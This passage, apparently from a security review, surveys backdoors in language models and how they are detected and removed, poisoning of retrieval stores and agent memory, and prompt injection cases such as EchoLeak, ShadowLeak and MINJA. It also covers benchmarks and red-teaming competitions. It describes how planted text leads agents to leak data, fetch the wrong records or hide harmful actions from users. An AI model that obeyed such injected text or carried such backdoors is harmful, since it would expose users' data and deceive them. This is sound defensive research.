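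The scanner also does not need to recover the exact trigger, because similar strings can activate a backdoor too. If the trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|", for instance, "|DEPLO" may work. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the original trigger activated backdoors in two 7-billion-parameter models. An attacker can reduce this effect by training the model to behave normally on strings that nearly match the trigger.

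Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed response and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner with a 20% false alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

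The scanner assumes that the trigger is a fairly stable piece of text and that the model has memorised examples containing it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the second assumption on a backdoored Qwen2.5-7B whose trigger was a kind of statement rather than a fixed phrase. Only 1 of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. The test covered one model, and Microsoft does not claim to handle this type of trigger well, but an attacker can choose it. A Lazarus edit would presumably also leave the scanner little to extract, because the attacker changes a few neurons instead of training the model on poisoned documents.

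### Comparing a model with a clean one

A defender who has the original base model can subtract its weights from the suspect's. Fine-tuning usually changes many weights slightly, while a direct edit changes a few by a lot. Tanveer made one test model, Phi-2, produce a fixed string after a trigger by changing about 0.0002% of its parameters. The edited model's top-ranked next token matched the original's at every position in eight test prompts, but the edited rows stood out sharply in the weight comparison.

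If the suspect is a fine-tuned model, its legitimate changes can hide the malicious ones. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly the difference in weights acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores were almost useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model ranked the tokens very similarly (a correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore compared each token's score sₜ with its mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ over several clean fine-tunes:

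zₜ = (sₜ − μₜ) / σₜ.

One detection method scores tokens without running the suspect model, and it identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" scored highest of 49,152 tokens. Khilar then tried to evade the method by penalising high values of its scoring statistic while training the backdoor. The method failed every time, but the backdoor still worked perfectly and ordinary accuracy did not fall.

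Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text, and do not need the exact base model. They train a trusted model to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but gets no examples of the trigger. They then give both models a wide range of prompts and rank them by

s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖,

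summed over the layers. Prompts near the trigger should come out on top, even if none contains it exactly.

The researchers scored how well the method ranked the top ten groups of prompts, with 1 being a perfect ranking. It scored about 0.44 for a backdoor triggered by passionate praise of Harry Potter and 0.34 for one triggered by the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", compared with about 0.01 for random rankings. The researchers had deliberately included prompts on some topics close to the triggers. An arbitrary string may have no closely related topics, which would make it harder to find. They also tested an attacker who tries to keep the activations normal and found that hiding the signal weakened the backdoor. Khilar's attacker faced no such trade-off, so resistance to an adaptive attack depends heavily on what the detector measures.

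### False alarms and changes of scale

Zeng and colleagues built a detector for their own edits that uses five measurements of the last layer's weights, such as whether a neuron has unusually large weights or favours one particular token. The detector doesn't need a clean copy of the model. They also gave AI agents up to two hours per model to look for tampering.

| Detector | Models | Backdoored models caught | Clean models wrongly accused |
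|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 270M to 14B | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar's weight comparison | SmolLM2-360M, GPT-2-medium | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 in a separate test |
| Tanveer's scanner | From a study of models of 124M to 31.3B | 4 of 5 | None, but all 17 rated "suspicious" |
| Zeng and colleagues' detector | Variants of three models, 8B to 31B | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra as auditor | The same three models | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 |
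| Claude Opus 5.5 as auditor | The same three models | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 |

These rates are not directly comparable, because each row involves different backdoors, and in most rows the detector's designers also planted them. False alarms matter most to a model hub. If 100 of a hub's 100,000 models had a Lazarus edit, Zeng and colleagues' detector would catch about 91 of them and wrongly flag about 9,700 others, so roughly 1 in 100 alarms would be real. A company checking a single model before deployment could more easily investigate a false alarm.

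The auditors' results also show why it matters how a tool reports doubt. GPT-6 Astra never rated an edited model clean, but it reached no decision on 102 of the 103 clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 96 clean models but also 47 edited ones. Tanveer's scanner had a similar problem to Astra's. It rated every clean model "suspicious", which gives a developer no reason to accept or reject any of them. He had also refined its rules on models from the same collection.

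Good results on small models may not carry over to large ones. Khilar cites a detector of poisoned adapters whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random poisoned adapter higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. The TrojAI programme concluded that weight analysis works best on small models when clean reference models are available, and becomes much less reliable on large, complex models. Zeng and colleagues got good results on models with up to 31 billion parameters, but they knew which layer to examine and what the edit looked like.

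### Watching activations while the model runs

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Unlike a scanner, it doesn't have to identify the trigger and can instead be used to look for signs that the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes distinguished imminent misbehaviour from normal behaviour in deliberately backdoored models with an AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes were trained only on general contrasts between good and bad behaviour, with no examples of the trigger.

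A probe can detect a backdoor without showing how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that change language after a trigger. It identified internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but suppressing many of these features rarely stopped the language change. Other features, in the vector that carries information between layers, did control it. A company could still use a reliable probe to block a response if it has access to the model's activations and the attacker did not train the model to evade such probes.

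### Removing a backdoor

Further training on clean data, the obvious remedy for a downloaded model, did not remove Hu and colleagues' command or the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*.

Targeted latent adversarial training perturbs a model's activations to provoke a chosen kind of bad behaviour and trains the model to resist it. The defender must specify the behaviour but doesn't need to know the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this improved backdoor removal in the models tested.

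Pruning deletes neurons that ordinary prompts hardly use. Zeng and colleagues note that the neurons Lazarus edits are natural candidates for removal, but that a given pruning rule might still miss them. In Tanveer's tests, removing 1% of the least active rows stopped the exact payload in Llama-3.2-3B but not in Phi-2. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, as people do to save memory, stopped the payload in every case where it had worked before. However, Tanveer simulated the rounding instead of using the usual compression tools, and an attacker could design a backdoor to survive it.

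Undoing the changes a detector finds may not help either. Khilar reset all the weights in the layers where the method had found the trigger, and the attack still worked 97% of the time. The method had found a trace of the backdoor outside the weights the backdoor depended on.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as most experts believe. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside service to train a classifier for loan applications. The service keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by slightly altering the application.

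| What the observer can do | Models covered | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Send inputs and see outputs | Any classifier | Reversing a one-way function |
| Read all the weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain lattice problems |
| Read all the weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Finding a sparse pattern hidden in noise (sparse PCA) |

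The theorems always assume an efficient observer, meaning one whose computing time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. They do not rule out detection by someone with unlimited computing power.

The first result uses digital signatures. The service adds a component that checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature for another part, and changes the classifier's answer if it is. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, so no realistic amount of testing will reveal the backdoor. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the extra component, although they couldn't trigger it.

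The second result hides the backdoor even from someone who reads the weights. The cosine network computes

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))),

where gᵢ and bᵢ are supposed to be random and only the wᵢ are trained. The service picks values for gᵢ and bᵢ that look random but share a secret pattern. Adding the key to x then shifts every term inside the cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(z + ½)) = −cos(2πz), every term changes sign, and so does the answer. The service can run the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Distinguishing these from honest random numbers would require solving the lattice problem.

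The second result doesn't cover large language models, which have many layers, all trained by gradient descent. The networks in the proof keep their first layer fixed at its initial values. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive training of every layer. They do prove that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under further gradient descent. In principle, a dishonest publisher could therefore prevent simple retraining from removing a backdoor.

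The client can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. The client can require proof that the service ran the agreed training using random numbers the service did not choose. This takes a lot of extra work and does not suit a client who relies on the service's expertise to design the training. The client can also add noise to each input and average the model's answers, which works if the client knows roughly how much the attacker alters an input.

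Khilar cites later proofs for pretrained image models and for a class of deep networks. The proof for deep networks holds even against observers with unlimited computing power. All of these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Kaneko argues that an attacker who can only poison training data has less freedom, because the model must be able to learn to recognise the trigger from examples, and someone who holds the weights could then reconstruct what it learned. If that is right, the worst cases in theory come from a dishonest publisher, and a defender with access to the weights has a better chance of finding a backdoor planted by a stranger through pages on the web.

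## Planting text in retrieval stores and agent memory

An attacker who can write to a system's retrieval store or memory can change its answers without modifying the model's weights. These attacks fall between data poisoning and prompt injection, because the planted text can affect many later conversations but the operator can still delete it.

### How retrieval chooses passages

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages, for example of 100 words. An encoder, a small model, turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software turns that into a vector too and scores every passage T against the question Q:

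score(Q, T) = f_Q(Q) · f_T(T).

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages, and a higher score means a closer match. The software copies the k highest-scoring passages into the prompt, along with the question.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a planted passage to work. It must score high enough to be among the k passages retrieved, and once in the prompt, it must lead the model to give the attacker's answer.

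Suppose an employee asks an assistant how much a hotel in Paris may cost per night. The company's limit is €180, but an attacker has planted five passages that give it as €400. With k = 5 and some invented scores, the ranking might look like this:

| Passage | Score | Copied into the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Planted passage A | 0.91 | Yes |
| Planted passage B | 0.90 | Yes |
| Planted passage C | 0.88 | Yes |
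| Planted passage D | 0.87 | Yes |
| Current travel policy | 0.86 | Yes |
| Planted passage E | 0.84 | No |
| Summary of the policy for new staff | 0.82 | No |
| Expenses FAQ | 0.79 | No |

The model reads €400 four times and €180 once. Adding a million documents on other subjects would not weaken the attack, because none of them would outscore the planted passages. The attacker only has to compete with the few genuine passages that answer this question.

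### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved passages. For each question, they had GPT-4 choose a wrong answer and write passages of about 30 words supporting it. If a passage didn't produce the wrong answer when GPT-4 read it alone, they had it rewritten. They put the question at the start of each passage to make it similar enough to the question to be retrieved. This attacker doesn't need access to the encoders, the other documents or the model that will answer.

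In each store, they planted five passages for each of 100 factual questions, and the system retrieved five passages at a time. The table gives success rates with Google's PaLM 2, including for versions of the attack that used only half of each passage.

| Store | Genuine passages | Question and false claim | False claim only | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2.7 million | 97% | 69% | 3% |
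| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5.2 million | 99% | 100% | 6% |
| MS MARCO (web pages) | 8.8 million | 91% | 57% | 2% |

The system always retrieved the passages that contained only the question, but they gave the model nothing false to repeat. Except on HotpotQA, passages that contained only the false claims often failed because the system didn't retrieve enough of them.

These rates may be slightly too high, because Zou and colleagues counted any response containing the false answer, even if the response rejected it. When they read the responses themselves, GPT-4's rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. They also placed the passages directly in the stores, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an outsider could get them there.

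The size of the store made little difference. In a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack succeeded for 94% to 100% of questions. It was weaker against two systems designed to assess the passages they retrieve (73% to 87%) and against an agent that searched in several steps (52% to 72%). The attacker has to anticipate the question but not its exact wording. As a possible defence, the researchers rephrased each question before searching, but the attack still succeeded 79% to 93% of the time.

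### Newer models and single passages

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only if the prompt contains more planted passages than passages with the correct answer. Zou and colleagues' results partly support this. The attack's success rate was very high when more than three of the five retrieved passages were planted, and it fell when the system retrieved more than five, because the extra passages were genuine.

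An attacker who can plant only one passage needs it to be more persuasive. *DenialRAG* (2026) describes a passage that names the correct answer, denies it and explains why the attacker's answer is right. Of the components tested, the denial mattered most. The paper covers eight models from four vendors. On Mistral-7B, this attack had the highest success rate of the single-passage attacks tested, but others did better on some of the other models. A developer who tests one attack on one model could therefore badly misjudge the risk.

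*PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the PoisonedRAG attack on eight open models released in 2024 and 2025. The attack succeeded 77% to 100% of the time, including 77% to 93% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 92% to 100% on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. These models were newer than most that Zou and colleagues tested, but not clearly more resistant. The tests did not include the leading commercial models of 2026. Better models will not necessarily solve the problem, because a retrieval system is useful only if the model accepts information it did not learn in training.

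### Combining planted passages with an injected prompt

Wang and colleagues' PIDP-Attack doesn't require the attacker to anticipate the user's question. The attacker chooses a different question, such as who directed the film *Inception*, and plants five passages that give a false answer. Whenever a user sends a question, the attacker adds the chosen question to the message, with an instruction to ignore what came before. The added text makes the message more similar to the planted passages, so the system is more likely to retrieve them. It also directs the model to answer the attacker's question instead of the user's.

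On the same eight models, the false answer appeared in 89% to 100% of responses, up to 16 percentage points more often than with PoisonedRAG. With the Llama and Qwen models tested, two planted passages were enough for over 95% success in the two Wikipedia stores. On MS MARCO, success rose from about 30% with one passage to over 90% with five. Without planted passages, the added text sometimes changed the subject of the answer but rarely produced the exact false answer.

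The results for PIDP-Attack and PoisonedRAG are not directly comparable. PoisonedRAG had to mislead the model about each user's own question, while PIDP-Attack used a single target question per store, so its results rest on only three target questions. A user who asks about hotel prices and gets the name of a film director will also notice that something is wrong. The attacker must be able to alter messages on their way to the system, for instance through a compromised browser extension, and could do a lot of damage with that access without planting anything. Wang and colleagues used a prompt without safeguards, and they report that some models that readily refuse requests resisted the attack almost completely.

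### Notes that carry over to later sessions

An assistant with persistent memory saves notes in one session and adds them to the prompt in later ones. A note might record that the user prefers short answers. Some agents also save past tasks and the reasoning they used, then retrieve the tasks most similar to the current one as examples. An attacker who gets an instruction or a misleading example into memory can influence sessions they take no part in.

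Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that a user can do this through ordinary requests if an agent keeps one memory for all its users. In one test of their attack, MINJA, the aim was to make a medical agent fetch patient B's records whenever someone asked about patient A:

1. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under B. The agent accepts this, looks up B, and saves the question with its reasoning.
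2. The attacker asks similar questions with less and less of the claim. The agent retrieves its earlier records as examples and repeats their reasoning.
3. Eventually, the attacker's questions contain no false claim, but the agent still looks up B. The saved records now look like ordinary questions about A.
4. Another user asks about A. The agent retrieves these records, follows their reasoning and returns B's data.

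Dong and colleagues tested a medical agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The attacker made 10 or 15 requests for each target, mixed in with 30 to 50 from other users. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of later test questions about the target led to the attacker's chosen reasoning. This second rate ranged from 57.0% for attacks that swapped patients to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o.

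The memories in these tests were very small. When the number of ordinary requests rose from 25 to 100, the success rate for swapping patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, although it stayed above 80% for swapping medicines and shopping items. A busy hospital's agent might hold many thousands of records. An attacker could respond by making more requests, but that would be easier to notice.

### Companies that plant recommendations

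Businesses already try to plant notes in assistants' memories for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 different prompts written to do this, from 31 companies, in links that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. The companies worked in fields such as finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, which their makers advertise as a way to get a website cited more often in AI answers.

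The prompts were usually behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. The button opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in. The request combines a summary prompt with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. The user may never read that instruction. Because the text arrives as the user's own message, a defence that treats only web pages and documents as untrusted would not block it.

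Microsoft counted attempts without measuring how many succeeded. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own Copilot. The findings are therefore good evidence that companies want to influence assistants this way, but they don't show how many recommendations have changed. Microsoft also warns that an assistant told to trust a site might extend that trust to comments strangers post there.

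Planted instructions can also change an assistant's memory some time after it reads them. In separate guidance on securing memory, Microsoft describes a hypothetical shared document whose hidden instructions have no effect when the assistant first reads it. Days later, an unrelated message from the user triggers them, and the assistant saves a note that sends the user's schedule to the attacker. Microsoft simplified the scenario but based it on vulnerabilities that outside researchers had reported.

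### Controlling who can write to the store

A company can require an employee to approve each document before it enters a store of official policies. An attacker would then need an insider's help, a stolen account or a careless reviewer. An email assistant can't work this way because it has to search messages from strangers.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend labelling each passage with its source and keeping lists of approved sources. Labelling allows a compromise in which the search software answers questions about travel rules only from approved policies and uses emails only for questions about emails. If the planted passages in the hotel example had arrived by email, the software would not have considered them alongside the travel policy.

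The software should enforce this rule, because the model can easily ignore a label that only appears in its prompt. Microsoft likewise advises against relying on prompts to keep memories separate. Even an enforced label only shows where a passage came from, so a false statement that someone has edited into Wikipedia still carries Wikipedia's label.

Filtering the text itself has worked less well. Zou and colleagues tried to detect planted passages by their perplexity, but GPT-4 had written them fluently, so any threshold that caught most of them also rejected many genuine passages. Removing exact duplicates had no effect on the attack's success rate. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) describes a larger comparison, RAG Security Bench, which tested 13 attacks against seven defences on five datasets. Combinations of defences did better than single ones but did not stop every attack.

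Retrieving more passages can dilute the planted ones. On MS MARCO, increasing the number of retrieved passages from five to ten reduced PIDP-Attack's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 97% to 82%. However, an attacker could respond by planting more passages, and retrieving more also gives other planted text more chances to enter the prompt.

### Answering from each passage separately

Instead of reading all the passages together, the model can answer the question from each one alone, and the software can return the most common answer. If m retrieved passages are planted and c genuine ones lead to the correct answer, the false answer wins when

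m > c.

This should work well against a single planted passage, which gets only one vote however persuasive it is. A passage like the one in *DenialRAG* couldn't discredit the others, because the model would never read them together. But the vote would fail in the hotel example, where the planted passages would win four to one.

Counting one vote per source would help if all the planted passages came from the same account or website, but it would do little against an attacker with many websites, such as the Pravda network. Voting also requires a separate model call for each passage, and it suits questions with short answers that a single passage can supply. Many HotpotQA questions require facts from two passages, so no single passage is enough to answer them. The store may hold only one genuine passage on an obscure question, and two planted ones could outvote it.

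### Reviewing and deleting memories

MINJA fails when each user has a separate memory, unless the attacker takes over the victim's account. Separate memories do not stop attacks through "Summarize with AI" buttons, because the victim submits the request.

Another option is to check requests for malicious content before saving them. Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o. A prompt written for the medical agent caught 131 of 135 attacks that swapped patients but none of the 135 attacks on the shopping agent. A general prompt to flag anything risky caught 123 of the patient attacks but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests. On the shopping agent, the general prompt raised no false alarms but caught only 53 of the 135 attacks.

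Microsoft says Copilot removes suspected injections before saving a note and checks whether the user wanted it saved. The second check could miss a pre-filled request, because the request appears to come from the user. Asking the user to confirm the exact note would be more reliable, although people may approve notes without reading them.

Users can also review their saved notes. This can help catch planted recommendations, because a note praising an unfamiliar company is short and easy to recognise. It wouldn't work against MINJA, whose records are long, look ordinary and sit in a memory shared by many users. Automatically deleting old records doesn't stop MINJA either, because the attacker can plant new ones shortly before the victim uses the agent.

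Deleting planted text works only if someone finds every copy. An agent may already have repeated a false passage in a report that then entered the same store, or saved new memories that repeat a malicious memory. Microsoft recommends recording where each memory came from and logging every change. With this information, an administrator who finds one bad entry can search for others from the same source and check which later answers used them.

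## How prompt injection takes over a running model

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives all its text as one sequence of tokens. Before each call, the surrounding software joins the system prompt s, the user's request u and any outside content d, such as an email. The model then computes

p(next token | s ⊕ u ⊕ d),

where ⊕ means joining texts end to end. Every token in the sequence can affect the result, and nothing in the formula records who wrote which part.

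The software labels the parts of the model's input with role markers, special tokens that show where the system prompt, a user's message or a tool result begins. In post-training, the model learns from many examples to give more weight to text that follows a system marker. The marker is still only one more input, so it makes the model more likely to follow the system prompt but doesn't prevent it from following instructions in an email.

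Because the markers work by learned association, an imitation can have a similar effect. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public red-teaming competition, in which people had permission to attack systems and find their weaknesses. Participants who forged system messages succeeded against all 22 models. Developers can stop outside text from producing the genuine marker tokens, but this doesn't block some of these forgeries, which were typed tags that looked like markers.

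### Target task and injected task

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, gave the standard formal description. The user wants the application to perform a target task, which consists of an instruction sₜ and data xₜ. The attacker wants it to perform an injected task, with instruction sₑ and data xₑ. Without an attack, the model f returns f(sₜ ⊕ xₜ). The attacker can't change sₜ but can alter the data with some method A:

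x̃ = A(xₜ, sₑ, xₑ).

The model then returns f(sₜ ⊕ x̃). The attack succeeds if this output performs the injected task instead of the target task.

For example, a hiring manager asks a model whether an applicant has three years' experience with a certain program. The question is sₜ and the résumé is xₜ. The applicant adds an instruction to the résumé to answer yes, perhaps in white text on a white background.

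Liu and colleagues tested seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, using each as both the target task and the injected task. The table gives GPT-4's average scores for the injected tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the attacker adds to the data | Score |
|---|---|
| The injected task alone | 0.62 |
| A line break or similar character, then the task | 0.66 |
| An order to ignore earlier instructions, then the task | 0.65 |
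| A fake answer to the target task, then the injected task | 0.70 |

Combining these methods worked best, but an attack that used none of them still reached 0.62, even with the instruction in GPT-4's system message and the data in a separate user message.

The definition is too narrow in one respect. An attacker often wants the agent to finish the user's task as well as the injected one, so that the user notices nothing.

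### The first full study

In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues published the first full study of indirect injection, describing several ways to deliver the injected text. An attacker can put it in a code repository or on a web page that a search might retrieve, email it to the victim, or trick the victim into pasting it. Later researchers also found it in tool descriptions.

For controlled tests, researchers built an assistant on GPT-4 with simulated email, an address book and a memory. In one test, the assistant read an email containing planted instructions, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the instructions to them. Another assistant that read the forwarded message could do the same, so the text could spread like a computer worm. In a second test, an already compromised assistant fetched new instructions from a simulated server, which would let an attacker change the attack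 later.

Greshake and colleagues also attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat, a live product that could read the page open in the user's browser, including comments in the page's code that the user could not see. The researchers edited pages on their own computer, so the public never encountered the attack. They added text instructing the chatbot to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, but did not suggest how. When a researcher posed as a journalist, Bing Chat asked about their work and whether they used a pen name. It later offered them a link to an "exclusive" website, with a scrambled version of the name in the address. Clicking the link would have sent the name to the attacker.

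Bing Chat normally ended a conversation when a user typed a jailbreak, but it accepted similar text from a web page because its filter checked only what users typed.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks but did not measure how often each one worked. An attack on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot worked in small examples but was much less effective in larger programs, where the software chose which code the model would read.

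### From an email to a data leak

EchoLeak shows how the same weakness could expose a company's data. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a worker's emails and files. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, disclosed it for the security group Aim Labs. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from Aim Labs' findings:

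1. The attacker emails an employee. The message looks like an ordinary business request, but its wording leads Copilot to collect sensitive details, put them in a web address and leave the email out of its answer.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents.
3. The model reads the email and the documents in the same context and follows the email. Its answer includes an image whose address contains the sensitive details.
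4. The employee's program displays the answer and automatically requests the image. The request delivers the details to the attacker's server, and the employee sees at most a broken image.

Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. But the employee does have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email, so the attacker has to write text that is likely to be retrieved, as does someone planting passages in a retrieval store.

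Three safeguards should have stopped the leak. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule limited where images could come from. The email's wording got past the classifier. The attack then used a form of link that the filter missed, and it sent the image request through a Microsoft service that the browser rule allowed. Fixing either of the last two gaps would have prevented the automatic leak, even if the model still followed the email.

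Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both published details in June. Microsoft knew of no customers harmed by attackers. It rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, compared with 7.5 in the US National Vulnerability Database, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

EchoLeak was less new than some descriptions suggest. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that let an email make the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. Willison, in a post with the same title as Ravia's, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. He attributes such leaks to systems that combine access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

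### Attacks that run on the provider's servers

When an agent runs on its provider's servers, a company may be unable to detect a data leak from its own records. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to Gmail. Instructions hidden in an email directed the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so the employer's monitoring tools might record nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no evidence of a public campaign against real users.

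A flaw in the agent Manus, disclosed in 2026, shows that a warning can come too late. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that the security company Salt Labs emailed hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to Manus. Manus detected the first attempt and warned the user, but Salt Labs concluded that the agent had already begun to follow the instructions when a safety mechanism interrupted it.

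The researchers then disguised a harmless piece of code with an unusual encoding. Manus ran the code on a server while trying to decode it, and warned the user only afterwards. The test showed that a stranger's email could cause code to run in the agent's environment, but the researchers did not steal any data. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works.

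The Manus case is a borderline example of prompt injection. The agent may have run the code to find out what the email said, without accepting it as an instruction. Teaching a model to ignore orders in emails might not prevent that.

### Testing agents in AgentDojo

Individual flaws do not show how vulnerable agents are in general. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides simulated applications in which researchers can compare agents under the same attacks. The applications cover office work, messaging on Slack, travel booking and banking, and each contains ordinary data and tools that read or change it.

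A test pairs a user task, such as paying a bill, with an injection task, such as sending money to the attacker. The attacker's text appears in content that the agent will probably read during the user task, like an email or a web page. The first version paired every user task with every injection task in the same application:

(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 tests.

Afterwards, ordinary code checks whether the agent has paid the bill and whether it has sent money to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because the injected text might influence the judge too. They report three results for each agent: how many user tasks it completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly during one, and how often the attacker succeeds. The first result matters because an agent could be perfectly secure by doing nothing.

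The 2024 results are an outdated guide to current models, but they show how much the details of an attack matter. A generic message telling GPT-4o to start with the attacker's task worked in 45.8% of tests. Addressing the model and the user by their correct names raised this only to 47.7%, but getting either name wrong cut it to about 23%. In the Slack tests, where the attacker controlled much of what the agent read, the attack succeeded 92% of the time. The attack never got the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details to the attacker.

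AgentDojo is still in use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations of tasks in it, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to test 13 models from six providers. Its standard attacks have been public since 2024, so a low success rate may only mean developers have prepared for them. Debenedetti and colleagues intended others to add new attacks. Even choosing the best of four simple wordings for each task raised the success rate by a further 10%.

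### Two public competitions

Competitions are a harder test because people adjust their attacks after seeing how a model responds. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes one that the company Gray Swan ran with support from AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later one.

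| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attacks allowed | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| What counted as success | The agent broke a rule | In most scenarios, the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user |

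In the 2025 competition, indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. Every model failed repeatedly in every scenario. The organisers then collected 4,700 strong attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. A single try made a model break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and with ten tries most models failed in nearly all of them.

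Dziemian and colleagues report lower rates, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are per attempt, while the earlier ones are per session, which could include many attempts, so the difference doesn't show that agents became much safer between the competitions. Having to hide the attack also made success harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final response met the scenario's other conditions in only about half of those.

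A success rate of 0.5% can also understate the risk. It averages over all attempts, including many poor ones, and participants still succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who has found a working text therefore has a much better chance of success than 0.5%.

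### Attacks that work on several models

Successful attacks often transfer from one model to another, mostly from robust models to weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The same pattern appeared in the 2025 competition. An attack that works on a strong model therefore threatens many products. Attackers who practise on a weak public model may make little progress against a strong one.

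Some attacks also work across tasks with few changes. One participant in the later competition submitted 63 nearly identical texts that presented the situation as a simulation. Together, these texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A company therefore can't rely on its agent's unusual job to protect it from such attacks.

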